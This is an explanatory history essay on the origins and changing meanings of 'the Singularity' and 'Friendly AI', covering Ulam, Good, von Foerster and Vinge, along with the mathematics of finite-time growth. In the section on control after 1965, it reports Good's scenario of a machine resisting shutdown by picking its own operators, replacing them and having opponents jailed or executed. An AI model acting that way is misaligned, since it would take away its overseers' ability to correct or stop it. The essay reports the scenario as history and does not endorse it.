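# "The Singularity" and "Friendly AI": where the two terms came from and how their meanings changed

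## What the two terms name, and what a singularity is in mathematics and physics

The Singularity, with a capital S, is a name for a predicted turning point in history caused by technology, in most versions by a machine more intelligent than any person. The word first appeared in this connection in 1958, in a sentence by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam about his late colleague John von Neumann. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made it a name in the 1980s, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune (2026) reported that such remarks drew new attention to a term people had mostly associated with science fiction.

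Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, coined "Friendly AI" around 2000 as a technical term for a very capable AI that reliably benefits humanity, whether or not it has a pleasant manner. Many people have since written the phrase in lower case for any AI that is well-meaning, safe or warm in tone. Researchers now mostly talk about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. "Friendly AI" and "the Singularity" share a history because Yudkowsky expected the Singularity and wanted the AI that set it off to be Friendly.

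The history of each term is easy to confuse with the history of the idea it names. Ulam's sentence contains the word "singularity" but concerns the pace of technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines. A history of the word "singularity" alone would omit the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that design better machines but called the result an "intelligence explosion", as the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

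People can also disagree because they use the same word for different things, which is called a verbal dispute. One test is to fix a definition and see whether they still disagree. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected Altman's statement and wrote that the term "has a precise meaning": machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself repeatedly, too fast for people to predict or control. But in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) noted that there are several definitions, most of them qualitative. He distinguished a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The weak singularity could happen without the strong one, and could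 happen slowly.

### Singularities in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops being well behaved. The usual example is 1/x at x = 0. Division by zero is undefined, and as x approaches zero from the positive side, 1/x grows without bound.

A singularity need not involve infinity, however. The absolute value of x (x with any minus sign removed) is finite at zero, but its graph has a sharp corner there. The curve has no single slope at the corner, so mathematicians count that point as a singularity too. Some singularities come only from the coordinates used to describe something. When a traveller walks over the North Pole, their longitude jumps from 0 to 180 degrees, although they move continuously.

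Complex analysis, which studies functions of numbers that fill a plane instead of a line, has a stranger kind called an essential singularity, near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. As z approaches 0 through positive numbers, the function grows without bound, and at z = 0.1 it is already about 22,000. Through negative numbers it shrinks towards 0, and at z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1 while its direction rotates faster and faster. Émile Picard proved that in every neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. Ulam's sentence uses the phrase "essential singularity", but nothing in it suggests that he or von Neumann meant it technically.

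### Exponential growth and finite-time growth

For forecasts about technology, the relevant variable is time. A quantity has a finite-time singularity if it grows without limit as time approaches a specific date. Exponential growth, however fast, never does this.

Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows continuously at 5% a year. Then dx/dt = 0.05x, and the solution is x = e^(0.05t). If the rate of increase is instead proportional to the square of x, so that dx/dt = 0.05x², x still starts out growing at 5% a year, but the percentage rate rises with x. It is 10% a year when x reaches 2 and 100% a year when x reaches 20. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth.

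| Year | Growth proportional to x | Growth proportional to x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | undefined |

For the first ten years, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the two quantities apart, but their doubling times differ. The exponential quantity doubles every 13.9 years for ever. The hyperbolic one first doubles in 10 years, then in 5, then in 2.5, and so on. This endless series of times adds up to 20 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 20. For year 21 the formula gives −20, which is meaningless because the equation no longer describes the quantity.

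Faster-than-exponential growth does not always produce a singularity. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, pointed out in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks to zero. If the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity, for instance, the result is an exponential of an exponential, which is enormous but finite at every date. But the physicists Anders Johansen and Sornette (2001) showed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that a percentage growth rate that rises with any positive power of the quantity, however small, does produce a singularity at some date, though that date may be far away. With an exponent of 1.01 instead of 2, the example above would diverge in year 2000 instead of year 20.

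This mathematics bears directly on the intelligence explosion, Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence. The expected result is superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Kendiukhov expressed the idea in equations. In this model, AI improves exponentially while people, whose ability is constant, do the engineering. Once AI matches its engineers, it takes over the work. Its level then enters the equation twice, as the quantity that is growing and as the skill of the engineer, so growth becomes hyperbolic. If processor speed stands in for intelligence and doubles every 18 months, and humans start a hundredfold ahead, machines match them after about 10 years and the formula diverges about 2.2 years later.

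Kendiukhov offered these numbers only as an illustration, and the lead in particular is close to a guess, since the estimates of the brain's computing power that the paper cites differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion. The result depends mainly on the assumption about returns. There is a finite-time singularity if a better engineer speeds up progress in proportion to its ability, but not if the gain is only logarithmic. Walsh pointed to a third possibility, in which each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before. Such a system could improve itself for ever and never do better than double its original intelligence. Good's loop of self-improvement is therefore compatible with divergence, steady growth or a plateau.

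Felten doubted that much in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment under the post that nearly every measure of human output has done so over the long run: population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The historical data support Christiano. Johansen and Sornette found that world population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of the past two thousand years, on a path consistent with a singularity around 2052. But they also recorded that population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, some eighty years before that date, and an infinite population on a finite Earth was never possible. Christiano also expected growth rates to stop rising at some point. The record therefore supports a long period of hyperbolic growth that slowed before reaching a singularity.

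Most believers in the Singularity have relied on a weaker claim, accelerating change, which holds that technological progress as a whole speeds up along a regular curve that can be extrapolated. That curve is usually an exponential, which has no special point. The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the last stretch of an exponential looks almost vertical on ordinary axes wherever the chart stops. If the chart is extended by a few decades, the old steep part flattens and a new one appears at the end. Someone who had drawn the graph in 1800 would have seen a singularity just ahead. Kelly's argument applies only to exponential curves, because a hyperbola goes to infinity at a fixed date, however long the chart is.

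The choice of scale also matters. Walsh remarked that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has established which scale is right. Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, still diverges in year 20 on a logarithmic scale. Loose usage makes these distinctions harder to follow. Even the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton, in his essay *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, wrote that 1/x increases "exponentially" as x approaches zero, when it increases hyperbolically.

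### Black holes: the singularity and the horizon

The more popular image of a singularity comes from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic structure of it. Physicists disagree about the exact definition. The most widely accepted approach is to look for paths that end. An observer on such a path would, after a finite time by her own watch, have no spacetime left to continue into. Picturing the singularity as an object at some location is therefore misleading, because a location needs a working geometry around it.

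The event horizon is distinct from the singularity. It is the surface around a black hole from inside which not even light can escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. Someone watching from a safe distance would see a falling traveller's signals arrive further and further apart, until she appeared to freeze just outside the horizon. The traveller would notice nothing unusual as she crossed. She could not locate the horizon by any local measurement, because its position depends on the whole future of the spacetime, including whatever falls in later. Once inside, she could not avoid the singularity, just as she could not stop time from passing.

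Kelly's essay describes an object passing a point beyond which no information can escape and calls this the singularity, but that point is the event horizon. This common mistake somewhat affects the argument, because the horizon limits what outsiders can see and involves nothing infinite.

Physicists have not settled whether anything in nature is truly singular. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), the astrophysicist Piet Hut treats the word as shorthand for a region where the present theory fails and a better one will show no infinity. His example is the early model of the atom, in which electrons orbited the nucleus like planets. Calculation showed that they would crash into it in far less than a second, so physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and quantum theory eventually replaced it. Hut presents his view of singularities as what physicists know, but the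 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some physicists treat singularities as an opportunity to discover new phenomena, and that the hope of removing them through quantum effects faces serious problems.

### What the metaphor suggests

People who applied the word "singularity" to history took different ideas from it. One is infinite speed, or at least a curve that goes vertical. Taken literally, this requires a finite-time singularity, which exponential growth does not produce. Scientists have sometimes objected to this use of the word for similar reasons. The physicist Theodore Modis recalled that the makers of the BBC programme *Horizon* found even his cautious work on the subject too speculative, and that the programme's scientists reserved the word for mathematical functions and phenomena such as the big bang.

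Another is the prediction horizon, the claim that people cannot foresee events beyond the arrival of minds greater than their own. Vinge gave this as the reason for the name in an interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, saying that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". The claim has little to do with speed. A goldfish could not follow a conversation between two people however slowly they talked, to use Vinge's comparison from a 2008 interview, which David Orban (2024) later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. The hyperbolic curve in the table, by contrast, grows ever faster but is perfectly predictable until it diverges.

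Vinge also recalled an objection from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said the change would be smooth and intelligible to those who took part, and that he intended to "ride that curve". His objection fits the physics to the extent that the traveller notices nothing at the horizon. Vinge granted that the limit might not matter if people became more intelligent along the way.

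In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) also chose the horizon, replying to Kelly that the metaphor refers to the event horizon and not to a point of infinity, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He accepted that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere but argued that its effects differ. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed far more. This part of the disagreement was largely about wording, since Kelly was attacking a vertical curve that Kurzweil said he had not meant. Kurzweil was slightly wrong about the physics, however. He wrote that the density at an event horizon is large enough to make it hard to see past, but a big enough black hole need not be very dense. A few hundred million Suns' worth of water at ordinary density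 would already lie within its own horizon.

The remaining suggestion is a break in the rules. In a 1993 paper, Vinge called the Singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded". This sense is the closest to Hut's account of singularities in physics, and it doesn't require an infinity. Johansen and Sornette similarly interpreted their own result as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. Hut drew a more modest conclusion about technology, that a forecast ending in a singularity has been extrapolated past its range and we can learn from it only that something else will happen.

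Writers usually mix these images. Altman (2025) opened *The Gentle Singularity* by writing that "we are past the event horizon". A traveller falling into a real black hole could not tell that they had passed it. Altman later wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", along one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly had used the same property of exponentials to conclude that the singularity never comes.

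## Before the name: von Neumann, von Foerster and Good, 1958 to 1982

### Ulam's sentence

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary. John von Neumann, who had worked on quantum theory, game theory, nuclear weapons and the design of early computers, died on 8 February 1957. The American Mathematical Society asked Ulam, a friend of twenty-five years, to write about him for its *Bulletin*. Ulam's memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), moves from personal anecdote to a survey of von Neumann's mathematics.

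The famous sentence is on the fifth page, among remarks on von Neumann's conversation and character and just before a paragraph on his sense of humour. In the lines leading up to it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilization might come to value abstract science less, and quotes him directly: "The interests of humanity may change". He then writes that one conversation centred on "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. These trends, he adds, made it look as though "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

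Ulam gave no date for this singularity and said only that humanity appeared to be approaching it. He did not mention intelligent machines in connection with it, although he discussed von Neumann's work on computing and automata a few pages later. The comment directly follows the remark about humanity's changing interests and may continue the same worry, that civilization could change so much that nobody in it would care about mathematics.

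It is unclear whether Ulam or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". Ulam put quotation marks around the remark about humanity's interests but not around the next sentence, which contains the word. A page later he described von Neumann's way of forecasting history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Such an extension can fail at singularities, so Ulam could easily have supplied the word himself. But he also recalled that von Neumann liked to comment on history "with a mathematician's formulation", and "essential singularity" would fit that description.

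An earlier draft survives in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam sent it on 30 December 1957 to the institute's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and apologized for having written it in haste. The draft, filed with their letters as Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), already contains the singularity sentence word for word, so the sentence was not a late editorial addition. Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word", but Ulam made some changes elsewhere, such as replacing "analytic prolongation" with "analytic continuation" and, in describing von Neumann's admiration for other people's "divination" of new truths, replacing "divination" with "intuition". The draft has no quotation marks around the singularity sentence either.

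Von Neumann's published views suggest what the conversation was about. In the magazine essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that technology was still accelerating on an Earth of fixed size. Because human reaction times set the pace of most activities, faster machines and communications had mainly enlarged the area over which people operated. Expansion had absorbed the resulting tensions for two centuries, but now "literally and figuratively, we are running out of room". He expected the crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and wrote that nobody could say how it would end. His examples included nuclear weapons, nearly free energy and deliberate control of the climate. He described computers as tools for calculation, planning and factory control, and did not suggest that they might outthink people. If the conversation resembled the essay, the approaching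 "singularity" was a political crisis that people would cause with their own inventions.

Von Neumann also discussed machines that build better machines, in a different context. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early ideas by the blogger lukeprog, quotes lectures from 1949 in which he described a critical size for automata. An automaton below that size can build only simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". This is close to an intelligence explosion, although it concerns complexity rather than intelligence. The lectures support the claim that von Neumann foresaw superhuman machines better than Ulam's sentence does.

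### How a conversation became a definition

Later writers gradually turned Ulam's report into von Neumann's own statement. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, correctly introduced it as a paraphrase by Ulam, but then wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term". EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, the year after his death. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, found the same mistake in a Forbes article. Forbes had also dropped Ulam's opening words about "one conversation", which turned a description of a discussion between two people into a prediction by one of them.

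A second wording attributed to von Neumann has less evidence behind it. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) gives it as von Neumann's "alleged definition", which places the singularity at the point where technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". A later article on the same website, *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2025), presents the same words as "von Neumann's own working definition". Neither article gives a source. IBM's explainer *What is the technological singularity?* paraphrases the wording and also attributes it to von Neumann.

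The definition is probably not von Neumann's. The 2025 version treats "the Singularity" as an established name, which it became only in the 1980s. It also says that human comprehension fails, which is the prediction horizon associated with Vinge. Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue in their present form, which is a different claim, because people might understand a change that ended their way of life. Fisher and Severini (2025) are more careful than most. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they describe von Neumann's role as part of "Singularitarian lore" and write only that he "is said to have noted" the approaching singularity.

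### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Two years after Ulam's memoir, the journal *Science* published a forecast of world population with a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, titled it *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*.

Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions and face nature together, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. The paper therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the size of the population, almost in proportion to it. That assumption leads to hyperbolic growth. The team fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time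 of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error over the whole period was about 7%. As t approaches 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026, the denominator goes to zero and N goes to infinity. The authors referred to this in passing as "the interesting singularity" and put an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way on the date.

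The formula did well for a while. The table compares it with actual population, in rounded figures.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The mathematician Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, population was still above the curve. But growth had been slowing since about 1970, and population soon fell further and further below it. By 2020 the curve implied growth of about 14% a year, while actual growth was near 1%. The predicted date passed in November 2026 with roughly 8.3 billion people alive. The population figures had already refuted the equation, though the passing of the date alone did not, because the stated margin of error runs into 2032.

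Von Foerster and his co-authors can hardly have expected an infinite population. Their subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, a condition that Science News left out of its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). They were arguing for birth control, through a mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They also ran the formula backwards and found that it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

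Von Foerster's equation was linked to the Singularity mainly in retrospect. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander (2019; recording in SSC Podcast, 2019) read it as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. In his account, the loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. He suggested that AI might restart it by turning money directly into researchers. Alexander called the essay "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to conversations with Christiano. The 1960 paper did assume that technology would keep pace with population, which supports part of his reading, but it made no prediction about machine intelligence.

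### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, made the central argument in a research lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would "clearly occur". He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

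The version that everyone cites came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Most of the monograph is about the brain, and in particular about how groups of nerve cells might store meaning, because Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The explosion takes up a single paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reprints in full. It runs as follows:

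1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

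The third step is fairly secure, at least for one round of improvement. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build. Since it is far better than people at design, it should be able to design a better machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers described the later rounds, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

The fourth step assumes that the improvements stay large enough and come fast enough, which Good did not state in the paragraph. In Walsh's example, every machine designs a better successor, but each gain is half the previous one, so there is no explosion. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. A machine that could design a better one also might not do so. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) himself remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one.

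The proviso in the last step is odd because people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, so it has to be docile before they know how. Whoever builds it must therefore make it docile without its help. The blog post at flyingpenguin objects to the word "docile" for a different reason, comparing it with the way men in power used to speak of educating women or enslaved people.

Many later quotations stop before the proviso. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and Danaylov both end at "the last invention that man need ever make", which turns a conditional statement into a promise. Good was partly responsible, because he also restated the argument without the condition. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build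 an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

As Danaylov points out, Good never used the word "singularity". History of Information credits him with originating the concept, but whether he did depends on which concept is meant. He has a strong claim to have originated the idea of an intelligence explosion. He also hinted at a prediction horizon with the phrase "in an unimaginable way", though he did not develop the idea there. He did not argue that technology as a whole follows a regular accelerating curve.

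### The claimed forerunners

Historians and enthusiasts have proposed earlier candidates. A useful test of each is whether it includes Good's essential step, in which an intelligence produces a greater one that can then do the same.

The earliest proposed precursor is the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Mahendra Prasad has argued in *AI Magazine* that Condorcet was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and to model it mathematically. Condorcet believed that human faculties could improve without limit, and that better education and methods would help people discover still better ones. This feedback loop is part of Good's idea, but it works through people over many generations and lacks the machine designer that makes Good's version fast.

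R. Thornton, the editor of an American religious periodical, came surprisingly close to the idea in 1847 while complaining about mechanical calculators in schools. Danaylov quotes him as wondering whether perfected machines might devise a plan "to remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". The sentence includes both self-improvement and incomprehensibility, though Thornton was being ironic to make a point about lazy pupils. Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would become the dominant species, but he is a weaker case because in his account people keep improving the machines.

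The American historian Henry Adams had a different idea. Fisher and Severini describe how he began in 1904 with the doubling rate of coal extraction and arrived at a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought itself. By 1909 he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025, a year before von Foerster's doomsday, though steady doubling never produces a vertical line. Adams was a forerunner of the idea of accelerating change, but he resembles Good only slightly.

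John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" is closer to Good's idea. In it, intelligent machines create a mind greater than their own, and the successors of humanity are no longer human. Campbell had the essential step, but he presented it as fiction and did not argue for it. In the 1965 paragraph, Good called it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

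Scientists had also come close to the idea by the early 1950s. Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. He predicted this without using Good's mechanism of machines designing machines. The comment *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* quotes the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch on a machine that copies itself and, because it can learn, "could make other machines better adapted to its environment". McCulloch was describing something like evolution, in which a better adapted machine need not be more intelligent. Good was still the first of these writers to set out the whole argument, starting from a definition and reaching a conclusion with a condition attached.

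### Control and prediction after 1965

Good later worried more about the condition. In a 1970 article that lukeprog quotes at length, he considered the suggestion that people could switch the machine off. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. It could later replace them with robots. Its opponents would first face ridicule, then prison or execution if necessary. Good concluded that people would have to watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. He proposed an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

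In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might save humanity or make it redundant. He thought a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict its impact, although the temptation to speculate was irresistible. Nine years later, Vinge used the word "singularity" in print for this prediction horizon.

By 1982 Good was asking what an ethical machine would need to know. He observed that philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years and were "nowhere near solution". He would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems. People would then be relying on the machine's answers about ethics before they had any settled way to judge whether it was ethical.

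## Vernor Vinge names the Singularity, 1982 to 1993

### The panel and the Omni column

Vinge had been writing about greater-than-human intelligence for sixteen years before he named what would follow it. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (Analog, 1966), a computer link makes a chimpanzee as intelligent as a person. According to a review by the science-fiction club NESFA, the chimp uses the link to memorize the secrets of the United States and then runs away. The story leaves readers wondering what the same technology would do to a human being. Vinge told Blaschke (2003) that its ending mentioned some of the consequences of a singularity, but "not the term".

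Vernor Vinge said he first used the term on a panel at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 interview in Lightspeed, he recalled arguing there that earlier inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them afterwards. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, he would catch up in a day or two. People faced with superhuman machines would be more like Vinge's goldfish. While Vinge was speaking, it occurred to him that this was a little like a black hole, from which outsiders can get only a few types of information. He traced the underlying idea back at least to the 1950s and thought his only real contribution on the panel was the word.

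Vinge used the word in print in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni, in an opinion column of about 900 words. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes the key passage. Vinge wrote that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as hard to see into as the middle of a black hole. He then said that the singularity already haunted some science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed "a nuclear war in between" to hold technology back enough for readers to follow the plot. The forecast in the passage is brief and gives no date.

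### Which use came first

Secondary accounts name different texts as the origin of the term. Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the Omni page as the first use in the modern technological sense. *Murder in deep time* (2009), a review of the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, credits that book with introducing the idea, and MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* points to Vinge's novels of 1984 and 1986. The blog Afflictor says Vinge coined the word in his 1993 paper. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, calls the same paper Vinge's first article on the topic. *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, a page on the History of Information website, correctly identifies the Omni column but dates it to January 1993, ten years late.

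The first spoken use of the single word "singularity" in Vinge's sense was at the 1982 panel, and the first printed use was in the Omni column. The evidence for the panel is Vinge's recollections from 2001 onwards. The column is also the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, whose editors are still looking for an older one.

The phrase "technological singularity" is harder to trace. Vinge told the magazine Locus in 2001 that he first used the full phrase on the panel, but in the 2008 interview with Orban he mentioned only "singularity". He could easily have confused the two after two or three decades. The Omni passage uses only "singularity". Among Vinge's main texts, the full phrase first clearly appears in print in the title of the 1993 paper, though an older example may well turn up, since he spoke on the subject throughout the 1980s.

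In the master's thesis *The Technological Singularity*, Stephens (2015) objects that people often wrongly credit Vinge with originating both the term and the concept. The objection is fair, since Ulam and Good came earlier, but Vinge was apparently the first to apply the term to the concept.

### A novel that skips the event

*Marooned in Realtime* ran as a four-part serial in Analog from May to August 1986, according to its ITTDB entry. Vinge avoided the novelist's problem by leaving the Singularity out. The novel's characters have "bobbles", impenetrable mirrored spheres inside which time stands still. A small group emerges from them about fifty million years from now to find everyone else gone. The survivors consider nuclear war, ecological collapse and aliens as explanations. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the book only implies that a Singularity took place in the gap.

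Stephens quotes the speech that argues for it. The speaker says that almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially, and that extrapolations that once looked absurd, such as men on the moon, had come true. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence, which the speaker calls "the basis of all progress". By the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal they could state without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, but the survivors could not understand them. The speaker therefore calls the disappearance "a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down", and finds it absurd to call it an extinction. The new models needed to describe the Singularity were "beyond our intelligence".

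In the speech, extrapolation fails once people raise their own intelligence, because the survivors are then trying to predict minds better than their own. The exponential trends alone would not produce such a break. The better minds are enhanced humans, and the argument doesn't depend on intelligent machines.

In the novel, this happens in the twenty-third century. But Stewart Brand (1999) reported in the essay *The Singularity* that Vinge, in an afterword dated 1985, predicted the Singularity would really happen, and within his readers' lifetime.

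### The 1993 forecast

Vinge presented the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the abstract, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end "shortly after". He again discussed science-fiction writers, who had run into "an opaque wall across the future", but now he treated this as an early symptom of the Singularity and expected other people to meet the same wall. He also expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster.

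He listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Someone builds computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

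The first route gets most of the attention, but Vinge thought the third, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so engineers could build on a mind that works. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and direct connections to nerves, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. It is therefore unclear when a person working with a computer starts to count as a superhuman intelligence.

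Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would also be safer, but he was not convinced. One of his reviewers pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". And because humans evolved to be competitive over millions of years, a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge based the runaway on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests changes only in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. Vinge saw no reason why they would not create still more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". This adds an argument about speed to Good's loop. The analogy covers only a single jump, so it doesn't rule out Walsh's case of shrinking gains.

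A colleague had complained that AI enthusiasts had been predicting such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range ends seven years after the thirty years given in the abstract, and it is still open in December 2026. The forecast relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of the four routes needed, and Vinge acknowledged that this was its weak point. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected that the factor might be as large as ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the smaller gap would close in about 15 years and the larger in about 50. The larger gap would delay parity until the 2040s, well outside Vinge's range, and he added that in this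 case the Singularity might never come, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work and hardware would stop improving.

Vinge continued to take that possibility seriously. In an email discussion that Hanson (1998) organized, he said he would bet first on a "very hard takeoff", in which superhuman intelligence arrives very quickly, and second on no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Ten years later he told Orban that a hard takeoff might last about a hundred hours. Most of his friends found this unbelievable. He thought it less implausible than they did, and found it very frightening.

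### The glut of technical riches

After quoting Ulam, Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", and added, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

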